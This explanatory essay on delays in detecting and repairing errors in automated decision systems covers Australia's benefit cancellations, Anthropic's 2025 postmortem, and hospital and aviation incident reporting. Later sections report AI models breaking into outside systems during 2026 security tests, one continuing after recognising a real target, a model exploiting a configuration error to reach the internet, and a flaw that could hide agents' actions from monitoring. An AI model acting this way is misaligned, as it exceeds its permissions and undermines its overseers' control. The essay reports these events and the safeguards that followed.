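The manager could also pause the software on day 90, when the report reaches her. Wrong decisions would then total 20 × 90 = 1,800, so the pause would prevent 2,200 of them. It would also hold up 980 correct decisions a day. If the pause lasted the remaining 110 days and the office cleared the backlog as soon as it ended, 107,800 correct decisions would be delayed by about 55 days on average. That is roughly 2,700 days of delay for every wrong decision prevented. If the people waiting need the money for rent, the pause could easily do more harm than the error.

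She has a better option if she knows which cases the error affects. If all 20 wrong decisions a day fall among 50 claimants with back wages, she can hold those 50 for staff to decide and let the software handle the other 950. The partial pause delays only 30 correct decisions a day.

A pause does less harm when the software cancels benefits instead of granting them, because people keep their payments while they wait.

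The formula counts wrong decisions but doesn't measure the harm each one does, which can grow faster than the delay. A tenant who misses one benefit payment may be able to borrow from her sister, but after three she may lose her flat, and receiving the missed payments a year later won't get it back.

### Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework kept cancelling job seekers' payments automatically after a 2022 law gave officials a choice about whether to do so. Officials had previously been required to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently missed required activities without a reasonable excuse. The new law changed "must" to "may" from 8 April 2022.

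The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people were affected. IDM's figure of 9,642 mistakenly includes the footnote number 2, which directly follows 964 in the Ombudsman's text. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting those 964 people.

| Part of the delay | Dates | Length |
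|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 8 April 2022 to September 2023 | About 17 months |
| Reporting | September 2023 | Little or none, because the lawyers who noticed told the department directly |
| Deciding | September 2023 to 4 July 2024 | Almost ten months |
| Repairing | July 2024 to early 2027 (expected) | About two and a half years, during a pause |

The agencies had a chance to prevent the error. In April 2021 Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked why the draft law dropped the word "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss the changes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, replied that it did not intend to change any process. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

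DEWR's policy staff and lawyers each had half of the information needed to see the problem. The policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood how the software cancelled payments, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording required.

Later checks also failed to detect the error. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not be assured that these tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia's quality checks were based on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. As with the US veterans' agency, a system that correctly followed the wrong rule would pass. Outside lawyers noticed the error only because they were advising DEWR on another matter.

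DEWR then took almost six weeks to request formal advice. A draft arrived in March 2024, and the final version in September 2024, two months after the pause. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have paused cancellations at the first warning, but found that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft. He wrote that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers "rather than assuming the risk for itself".

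The formula gives a rough estimate of the harm caused by waiting. The 985 decisions took place over 818 days, or about 1.2 a day. If the rate was steady, about 350 of them came after the first warning and about 130 after the draft advice. DEWR later repaid affected people about A$1,450 each on average. Based on that average, a pause in September 2023 would have left about A$500,000 with job seekers by July 2024, even if every cancellation had turned out to be justified. Some people might also have been less careful about keeping appointments, but this is minor compared with the harm of unlawfully stopping someone's only income.

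The pause prevented more wrong decisions than any other step. If DEWR had kept cancelling payments at the same daily rate until its repair was ready, it would have made more than 1,000 further decisions by the start of 2027.

However, the pause did not cover a separate provision under which the software wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments. DEWR did not pause that provision until 24 September 2024. DEWR also made no public announcement of the first pause in July. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that they might lose their payments if they missed another requirement, although cancellations of that kind had stopped seven months earlier.

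### What repayment left out

Each cancellation cost a person four weeks' income, and they had to apply again to restart their payments. DEWR first contacted the people affected on 5 June 2025. By 1 December, it had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The average repayment was close to four weeks of the basic payment for job seekers, so it covered almost none of the resulting costs, such as loan interest or penalties for missed bills. People had to claim those costs separately.

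DEWR initially offered compensation only to people who it thought would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. It argued that the government's compensation scheme requires a finding of actual loss in each case. This has some logic, since a lawful decision could have led to the same cancellation. But the Ombudsman found the approach unfair, because every cancellation had been unlawful and DEWR was asking people to document events up to three years old. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened.

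The delay therefore allowed more cancellations and made the resulting losses harder to prove. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness, which would have made it even harder to keep old bills and bank letters.

In October 2026 DEWR was preparing to invite people to claim for incorrect cancellations in batches, using its own data to identify those most likely to qualify. The claims can cover non-financial losses, although a payment can't undo months of stress.

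Immigration New Zealand's software approved 32 visitor visas over three years without the assessment that an officer was supposed to make, the Otago Daily Times reports. Most of the delay was in detecting the error, because the people who received visas had no reason to complain. Once the agency noticed, the repair took two months. In the case of New Zealand's winter payments, staff noticed the error within days, and nearly all the delay was in reporting.

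By the time officers reviewed the 32 visas, 20 holders had already travelled. The agency knew of no harm from those visits, but refusing a visa after the trip couldn't have prevented any.

### Three faults in Claude's answers

Private companies can repair software much faster, but they may still struggle to find the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the infrastructure that runs the models, not in the models themselves.

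| Fault | Began | Ended | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Fix released from 4 September, on every platform by 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | 9 to 18 days |

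Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If users gave a thumbs-down to 5% of normal answers and 25% of faulty ones (both invented figures), having 0.8% of answers faulty would raise the overall rate only from 5% to 5.16%. Anthropic would need about 300,000 ratings from before the fault began and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

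After Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it distributed requests, many more went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. In the invented example, the thumbs-down rate would rise to 8.2%, and fewer than 1,000 ratings from each period would be enough to detect the increase.

The formula for wrong decisions needs adjusting here because the daily number varied. A day at 16% would do 20 times as much damage as a day at 0.8%. Early detection is worth more when an error can spread, but errors are hardest to detect when they are small.

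Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the server change, which looked routine. By then all three faults were active and producing different symptoms on different platforms. Some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic normally runs standard test sets and spot checks on a change, then releases it to a small "canary" group before everyone else. The tests missed these faults partly because Claude often still reaches a good answer after an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that nobody had reported. The fault that dropped the most probable word was especially hard to find because it could appear or vanish depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

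An error rate can also understate how much a fault affects users. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Anthropic's first notice, in which the company said that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The later account showed that about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Both statements can be true, because if each request has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 50 has about a 40% chance of at least one failure. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others.

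Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems customers use. It added a pre-release check for unexpected characters and promised tools that let engineers investigate users' complaints without compromising privacy. Users' descriptions of specific changes had helped it separate the three faults, which a thumbs-down alone could not have done. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, which does not give the total number of bad answers.

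### Tools for shortening the delay

An organisation can limit the damage from an error before it has a repair.

| Tool | What it reduces | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The number of people exposed to a new fault | A small group that resembles the rest | Rare faults take longer to show |
| Rollback | The time spent waiting for a repair | An earlier version that still works | Useful changes are lost too |
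| Suspending a decision during an appeal | The harm to people who appeal | An appeal, and something the person already has to lose | The organisation may pay people who later lose |
| Pausing the system | All new wrong decisions | A safe way to manage without the system | Correct decisions have to wait |

A staged release reduces the number of wrong decisions per day. Suppose an office releases software to everyone at once, and it makes 20 wrong decisions a day. Nobody sees a pattern until the software has made 100 errors, which takes five days. Reporting the problem, deciding what to do and repairing the software take another 140 days, so it makes 2,900 wrong decisions before the repair.

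Now suppose the office first uses the software for one claimant in 20. It makes one wrong decision a day, so the pattern takes 100 days to appear, but the total is only 240 wrong decisions. In both cases, 100 errors occur before anyone notices the pattern, so nearly all of the reduction comes afterwards. But if the office ends its trial after a week, it will have seen about seven wrong decisions and will probably release the faulty software to everyone.

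A rollback shortens repair time because the organisation can restore the old version first and work on the fault later. OpenAI ended the worst of its GPT-4o problem this way in about a day. A rollback also lets an organisation act on weaker evidence. Anthropic could not reproduce the dropped-word fault on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution. Waiting for proof would have exposed more users to the possible fault, and reverting had little downside.

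A rollback could not have helped with Australia's cancellations, because any earlier version of DEWR's software would have made the same mistake. The law changed in April 2022, and the software kept doing what had been lawful before then.

Suspending a decision during an appeal protects the person who objects but doesn't change the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that automatic payment suspensions undermined job seekers' ability to challenge penalties. He recommended that people in the framework's penalty stage ideally have five days to get back in touch or explain themselves before their payments stop.

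Suppose an office decides to cancel 1,000 people's benefits, 20 of them wrongly. Ten of the 20 appeal, and so do 40 of the others. If an appeal suspends the cancellation, the ten wrongly treated people who appealed keep their income while they wait, and the office pays the other 40 for a few more weeks. It may not get that money back, and some people may appeal only to gain time. The ten wrongly treated people who don't appeal still lose their payments, and the system keeps making the same error.

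If the office refuses someone's first application, suspending that decision does not help her, because she has no existing payment to keep. She would need a provisional payment while somebody reviews her case.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 two AI companies paused some of their own work after AI agents took unauthorised actions on computer networks. These cases did not involve people's benefits, but the companies faced the same choice of whether to stop before they had a fix.

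On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It blamed a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic paused outside testing of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly paused internal testing.

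By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed the outside tests with a program that monitors for attempts to escape the test environment. The program blocks the attempted action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of models with reduced safeguards must also keep those models in isolated systems, with no internet access by default.

Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks to make sure that training did not reward a model for evading monitoring. Most exercises had resumed by the end of August, while some remained on hold for human review or further changes. This restart resembles a staged release, since the riskiest parts come back last.

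Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its general pledge to pause, so a company can evidently stop part of its work without such a pledge.

OpenAI slowed much of its model development in August to secure its training and testing environments. But in September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

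Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, including ways to escape isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Correcting only the configuration error would have left the other weaknesses in place. A pause can therefore be useful even when the known fault is easy to fix, because it gives an organisation time to look for others.

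OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

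The same tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version, so people using the released version remained unprotected for months. Repair time should therefore include the time it takes for a correction to reach the system in use.

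These pauses did less harm to the public than the one in the invented benefit office. OpenAI's pause in training didn't leave anyone waiting for rent money, and the companies bore most of the burden themselves. A public agency usually has to weigh the people harmed by its errors against the people harmed by a pause.

DEWR is also restarting the framework in stages. Its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* says that each provision will resume only once the department's secretary is satisfied that the decisions and the software comply with the law. Two provisions resumed on 26 October 2026. People Matters (2026) reports that the department expects the provisions on persistent failures to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

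DEWR now says that its secretary will stop decisions immediately if he has reasonable concerns that the system is not operating lawfully. Under such a rule, the outside lawyers' warning in September 2023 might have stopped the cancellations in days instead of ten months. An official could still dispute whether a concern was reasonable, but could no longer wait for certainty. As with the statistical tests for reports of harm, acting sooner means accepting more false alarms.

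### Repairs that create new errors

Acting quickly is safest when the action is easy to reverse. A permanent change to the software can introduce a new fault, particularly if nobody fully understands the original one.

DEWR discovered in April 2020 that a software error was keeping job seekers in the framework's penalty stage for too long, and it later found a second error with the same effect. It released repairs for both in August and September 2023, more than three years after the first discovery. Even after that delay, the repairs caused a third error, which DEWR found in February 2024. By then the software had wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

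Something similar happened at Anthropic. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly, and that fault then began to affect users. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

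### Why old data can cause overshoot

A repair can also go wrong because it responds to conditions that no longer exist. Suppose an office adjusts an income limit every month. Let e be the amount by which the limit is too low, and let k be the strength of the response. If the office knows the current error, each month's adjustment gives

next e = e − k · e = (1 − k) · e

The error shrinks toward zero if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2. If k is 1, the office removes the whole error in one step. If k is between 1 and 2, the office overshoots each time, but by a smaller amount. In an earlier example, a manager moved the limit by two and a half times the gap, so her k was 2.5 and the error grew.

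Now suppose that the office's figures are a month old. It subtracts k times the previous month's error from the current one:

next e = e − k · (previous e)

The error now dies out only if k is between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens if k is 1.2 and the limit, previously correct, becomes £10 too low in month 0. A negative number means the limit is too high.

| Month | Error with current data | Error with month-old data |
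|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 1 | −£2.00 | £10.00 |
| 2 | £0.40 | −£2.00 |
| 3 | −£0.08 | −£14.00 |
| 4 | £0.02 | −£11.60 |
| 5 | £0.00 | £5.20 |
| 6 | £0.00 | £19.12 |

With month-old data, the limit stays the same in month 1 because the office's figures still show no error. By month 2 the office has raised the limit by £12, which leaves it £2 too high. The manager's figures still show the £10 error from month 1, so she raises the limit by another £12, leaving it £14 too high. By month 6 the limit is £19.12 too low, almost twice the original error. The swings keep growing, even though the manager responds promptly to accurate figures every time.

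We find the limit on k by looking for solutions in which the error is multiplied by the same number x every month. Substituting this into the rule gives x² − x + k = 0. When k is greater than ¼, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings back and forth and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k each month. The swings therefore shrink only if k is less than 1. The limit is lower with older data, falling to about 0.62 when the figures are two months old.

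One remedy is to make smaller changes. With month-old data and a k of ¼, the error falls from £10 to £7.50, £5 and then about £3.13, and never overshoots. Another is to wait until the figures reflect the last change before making the next. If the office adjusts the limit only every second month, even a k of 1.2 shrinks the error, because the month-old figures then match the current error.

Either remedy leaves some people with wrong decisions for longer. In the meantime, the office can protect them by holding any refusal close to the limit until staff have checked it. It can do this without knowing exactly how far the limit should move.

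## Records of errors and whether organisations learn from them

A repaired error can come back once the people who understood it have left. Organisations usually rely on written records to prevent this, and they keep several kinds, each useful for a different purpose.

### Four kinds of record

Suppose the benefit office has corrected its rule on back wages. It now needs a different record for each of four tasks: finding the people it wrongly refused, warning other offices that use the same software, working out how the rule passed its checks, and making sure somebody introduces better checks.

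| Record | What it contains | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The facts, rule, software version and result for every decision | Find everyone affected by a fault |
| Incident report | An account of one harm or near miss, sent to someone expected to act on it or learn from it | Start an investigation and warn others |
| Review of causes | An explanation of why the error happened and why earlier checks missed it | Choose a repair that removes the cause |
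| Recommendations register | Each recommendation, the person responsible, the deadline and the evidence of completion | Check whether the promised changes happened |

Without a good decision log, an error can keep harming people after a government has admitted it. When Australia stopped relying on income averaging in November 2019, Services Australia did not know which debts depended on averaging. ZDNet's *Ombudsman report shows Centrelink's data-matching tool was mostly a waste of time* reports that staff had to sort the debts by hand. The agency froze each averaged debt once staff had identified it, but for some months it kept collecting debts that it knew were likely to lack a sufficient legal basis. The government first estimated that it would refund about 470,000 debts, and later raised the number to 507,000.

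The Ombudsman concluded that Services Australia should have noted on each person's record how it had calculated the debt and from what evidence. Staff could then have immediately listed the debts based on averaged income. They might still have struggled to freeze these debts, because the agency said its software could not separate them from the person's other debts.

A recommendations register can show how much of an accepted recommendation an agency has carried out. *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (Anderson, 2022) followed up 77 recommendations that the Ombudsman's office made to Australian agencies between July 2019 and June 2021. The agencies accepted 73, carried out 32 in full and 35 in part, and did not carry out the other six. The report's headline figure of 92% combines full and partial completion. Agencies had fully carried out 44% of the accepted recommendations, although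 some had had less than four months to act when the follow-up began.

The follow-up seems to have prompted some of the progress. After the office sent agencies its preliminary findings, several took further action, and one set dates for recommendations it had previously only noted or partly accepted.

Anderson left out the office's 2017 and 2019 recommendations on Robodebt's automated debts because the government had paused the scheme. This makes sense for a recommendation about the wording of Robodebt's letters. But some lessons, such as checking a calculation against the law before automating it, matter most when an agency builds its next system. A register that closes every entry when a programme ends loses those lessons.

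### What an incident report needs

An incident report is useful to outsiders only if they can understand it without calling its author, and many reports do not meet this standard. At a teaching hospital in Scotland, staff classed 81 surgical incidents between 2004 and 2009 as the most serious kind. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system* found that 31 of those reports lacked vital information and that 19 of the incidents did not meet the criteria for that class.

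For an automated decision system, another organisation would need at least these fields:

- A reference number for each affected decision, as on the Helios form
- The system's supplier, version and settings
- The dates when the error began and when someone noticed it, with any uncertainty stated
- The system's output, the output it should have given, and the rule or evidence that shows the difference
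- The number of people affected, the harm to them, and whether each figure is a count or an estimate
- The cause, marked as confirmed or suspected
- Any action so far, such as a pause, rollback or repayment
- Other organisations that use the same component, and whether anyone has told them
- The person responsible for the next step, and its date

A busy clerk won't fill in a nine-field form for every anomaly. Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that reports need little detail, because they are meant to trigger an investigation and early accounts are often wrong. For example, a report that a patient received somebody else's medicine is enough to justify an investigation.

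Software makes it easier to combine a short report with a full record. A clerk could press a button beside a suspicious decision and write one sentence, and the system could automatically attach the version, settings and reference number. An investigator would later add the cause and the number of people affected. This works only if the system keeps a log of its decisions, because without one, nobody can reconstruct the settings after the system changes.

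### Correcting an error and questioning the rule

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error while keeping its existing policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, it also changes the policies, objectives or assumptions that led to the error. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is too cold is doing something like single-loop learning, while someone who asks whether the room needs to be that warm is doing double-loop learning.

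Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets funding for older people's home care, shows the difference between single-loop and double-loop learning. The government made single-loop learning easier by letting assessors reopen a finished assessment and correct the answers, but it kept the ban on overriding the algorithm's result. According to The Medical Republic, one expert criticised the editing function because it leaves deeper questions about the tool unaddressed. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether consistency justifies the ban, and changing the ban if it doesn't.

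This distinction differs from the one between correcting a case and correcting a system. If the benefit office rewrites its software to treat back wages as the law requires, it has corrected the system, but the learning is still single-loop because its policy was already right. Single-loop learning is enough for many errors. Reconsidering the office's purpose after every typing mistake would leave little time for other work, and officials have no authority to rewrite a statute because they would prefer a different one.

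Argyris and Schön thought that double-loop learning is rare because people want to avoid embarrassment and blame. A clerk who reports that a policy is wrong, unlike one who reports a wrong figure, is criticising whoever approved the policy.

### Does reporting make hospitals safer?

Most of the research on this question comes from hospitals. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviews 43 studies from January 1999 to March 2014. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 examined what changed after staff reported incidents.

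The eight comparisons gave no firm evidence that reporting works better than the alternatives. In an Australian intensive care unit, staff reports revealed more preventable incidents than a review of medical records and used fewer resources. In an English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or returns to the operating theatre that appeared in the medical records.

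Of the other 35 studies, 33 described single-loop changes such as new labels, forms and double checks. In one, medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year after two people began checking each medicine before it was dispensed. Twelve studies described training, but only one reported that it had directly reduced errors. Ten studies claimed changes that might count as double-loop learning, such as a better safety culture, but Stavropoulou and colleagues found that none gave enough evidence for the claim.

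The 33 out of 35 is not a success rate, because studies were included only if they had data on a comparison of methods or on changes that followed reports. A hospital that collected reports and did nothing would rarely appear. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a less favourable result from an earlier study, in which only 3% of reported incidents led to a written recommendation on how to prevent a repeat. That is very low, even allowing for incidents that don't need one.

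The lack of evidence for double-loop learning doesn't prove that it never happened. Few of the studies were designed to measure it, and some hospitals may already have had a good safety culture. Attitudes can also take years to change, and hospitals usually introduce several safety measures at once.

### Why hospitals collect so much and learn so little

Macrae blames the way hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation. Hospitals built the forms and databases but not the teams that investigate, so "we collect too much and do too little". Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English health service's national system. Another report of an ordinary fall adds almost no new information, and hospitals could count falls in other ways.

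Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of incident reporting in the health service was equivalent to 1,184 employees filling in forms full-time. If a thorough investigation took four people a month (an invented figure), the same staff could complete 296 a month, or about 3,550 a year. But the national system in England received 5,235 reports of severe harm or death in the six months from October 2011. By this rough calculation, even if nobody spent any time on forms, the health service could thoroughly investigate only about a third of its worst incidents, so it has to choose the ones it can learn the most from.

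Macrae also warns against using the number of reports to measure safety. A fall in reports may mean that staff have fixed the problem, stopped noticing it or grown tired of reporting it. Many reports of the same problem suggest that staff are willing to speak up but that nobody is learning from the reports. This happened at New Zealand's ministry when staff kept asking about the suspended winter payments.

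Many errors are never recorded in the database. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 practitioners at a hospital in Ontario about problems they could solve on the spot. Most said they usually fixed the problem and forgot about it. They thought near misses weren't worth reporting, or saw each patient's problem as a one-off. Similarly, a benefits clerk who corrects back wages in every file she handles without reporting the error helps those claimants, but nobody else learns that the rule is faulty.

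The two critiques of hospital reporting differ on who should run it. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that it works best when clinical teams run it, because they understand the incidents and can change how they work. Macrae favours an independent safety team that reports to the board, since a manager may filter bad news or punish whoever brings it. A benefit office could combine the two approaches by letting the claims team investigate its own errors while an independent team receives every report and can take over a case.

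### The aviation model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, makes it easier to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more detail. They then remove identifying information before adding the report to a public database.

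The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, gives people a further reason to report. It generally waives the penalty for people who break a rule unintentionally if they report the event to NASA within ten days and have committed no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can remove it. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter. It can't order repairs, so the system depends on the recipient's authority and willingness to act.

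Stavropoulou and colleagues note that experts often credit incident reporting with helping to make flying much safer. Its separate contribution is hard to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The number of reports doesn't measure it either, since people choose whether to send them. Macrae argues that reporting worked in aviation because the industry already had decades of experience investigating accidents. If he is right, a new database for software errors will achieve little unless somebody also pays for investigators.

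### How far these lessons apply to software

Corrections are easier to spread in software than in hospitals. A supplier can send a corrected rule to every customer, while a hospital that learns two drugs have confusingly similar labels must change the habits of hundreds of nurses. Macrae describes the ideal in aviation as the discovery of one defective wire leading to rapid action on every aircraft of that type. Copies of the same software can share a fault even more exactly than aircraft of the same type.

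A software team can also turn an old incident into an automatic test. The benefit office could remove the names from the fifty files with back wages and run every new version of the system on them before release. The office would then still check for the error after everyone who remembered it had left.

But such a test can also preserve an old mistake. Australia's employment department tested its software against its own business rules, which no longer matched the law. Each test therefore needs a note of the law it is based on and a date for rechecking it.

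Aviation's lessons apply less well to noticing errors. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows something went wrong and has a strong reason to care. A wrongful refusal looks like any other to the official who signs it, and it doesn't endanger them. Staff reports can therefore supplement random checks and appeals but can't replace them. Even in medicine, where harm is often visible, *Patient safety in primary care* cites a study in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events.

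Some software companies publish regular accounts of their failures. GitHub (2026), whose platform stores and manages code, reported five incidents that degraded its services in August and described its planned repairs. However, GitHub's customers notice at once when its service stops working, so the company gains little by staying silent, whereas an employer whose screening software wrongly rejects applicants could stay silent for years.

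### Databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is meant to do for AI what shared reporting does for aviation. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. Researchers can look up earlier failures of, for example, facial recognition.

The database's main weakness is that most of its information comes from the press rather than from people who work with the systems. Journalists cover errors that are dramatic, easy to explain or embarrassing to a well-known company. The database holds well over a thousand incidents, whereas English health staff filed more than 600,000 reports in six months. The two reporting systems have very different sources, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is safer than hospitals.

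In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents from the database. They concluded that uncertainty is unavoidable and may concern an incident's cause, the extent and severity of the harm, or the technical details of the system. Engineers need this information to prevent a repeat.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. The criteria include the harm, the people affected, and the system's data, model and task. If agencies in two countries use the same criteria, they can combine their reports and may notice that both have had trouble with the same supplier. The framework is voluntary, however, and doesn't give anyone a reason to file reports.

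A news-based database can help show what kinds of AI failure are possible, but neither it nor a common reporting form can show how often AI systems fail. That would require the number of decisions as well as the number of errors. A rise in recorded incidents may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, and Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents. All three companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular, whose supposedly simulated tests had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

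| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini model enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic halts its security tests and finds its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and affected organisations |
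| Late July | Irregular tells the developers whose models were involved |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents publicly |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

Irregular says the cases had a single cause. In August, it told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). It later said the same of Google and OpenAI, which had also had incidents in Irregular's tests (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was a separate incident, in which the models exploited a previously unknown weakness to reach the internet.

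Anthropic's search supports the explanation. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

### Could earlier sharing have helped?

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July helped Anthropic find its own incidents, even though they had a different cause. Anthropic began its review because of the announcement and found the incidents within three days. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. A database that relied on news stories would have contained nothing about these cases until Anthropic disclosed them.

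Most of the delay came before anyone had anything to share. Anthropic had records of its tests from April, but it did not find the incidents in them until July. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs in its review. If someone had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, the chance of finding even one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. A 95% chance would have required reading roughly 55,000 runs. An automatic search of every transcript is much better suited to an error this rare, and Anthropic has since promised stronger monitoring.

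If Anthropic had found the April incident within days and told Irregular, Irregular might have corrected its test environment before Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. This assumes that Irregular was right about the shared cause and that it would have acted quickly. Google or Meta could have warned the others in the same way.

Once Irregular knew of the problem, private warnings spread quickly, and by 5 August it said it had "no current open issues". The seven-week gap between Anthropic's announcement and Google's therefore probably did not lead to further incidents of this kind at Irregular, but it did mislead outsiders about what had gone wrong. Constantin points out that four laboratories losing control of four models would suggest a problem with what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment suggests poor management of a supplier. Other testing firms could also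 have checked their own arrangements more urgently if they had known how many clients were involved.

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether it had other affected clients. The firm said it was still investigating, and a testing firm may also have to keep its clients' affairs confidential. An independent body like NASA's could have solved this problem by announcing that one fault had affected four developers, without naming them.

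A record that gave only the faulty connection as the cause would also omit how the models behaved. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that it had reached a real system unrelated to the exercise, but another continued after recognising that its target was probably real. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told that they had no internet access. Closing the connection is single-loop learning, while asking whether a model should ever continue after recognising a real target, whatever its instructions, is double-loop learning. That question also applies to laboratories that have never hired Irregular.

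### A recommendation that did not reach aged care

Australia's experience after Robodebt shows that even an excellent review of what went wrong may not change the next system. In 2023 the royal commission recommended that government websites explain in plain language how automated decisions work, and that agencies let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. The government accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

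The health department introduced its aged-care algorithm more than two years later. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had not carried out the commission's recommendations on transparency. The department published information about the funding algorithm only that month, almost a year after it began operating.

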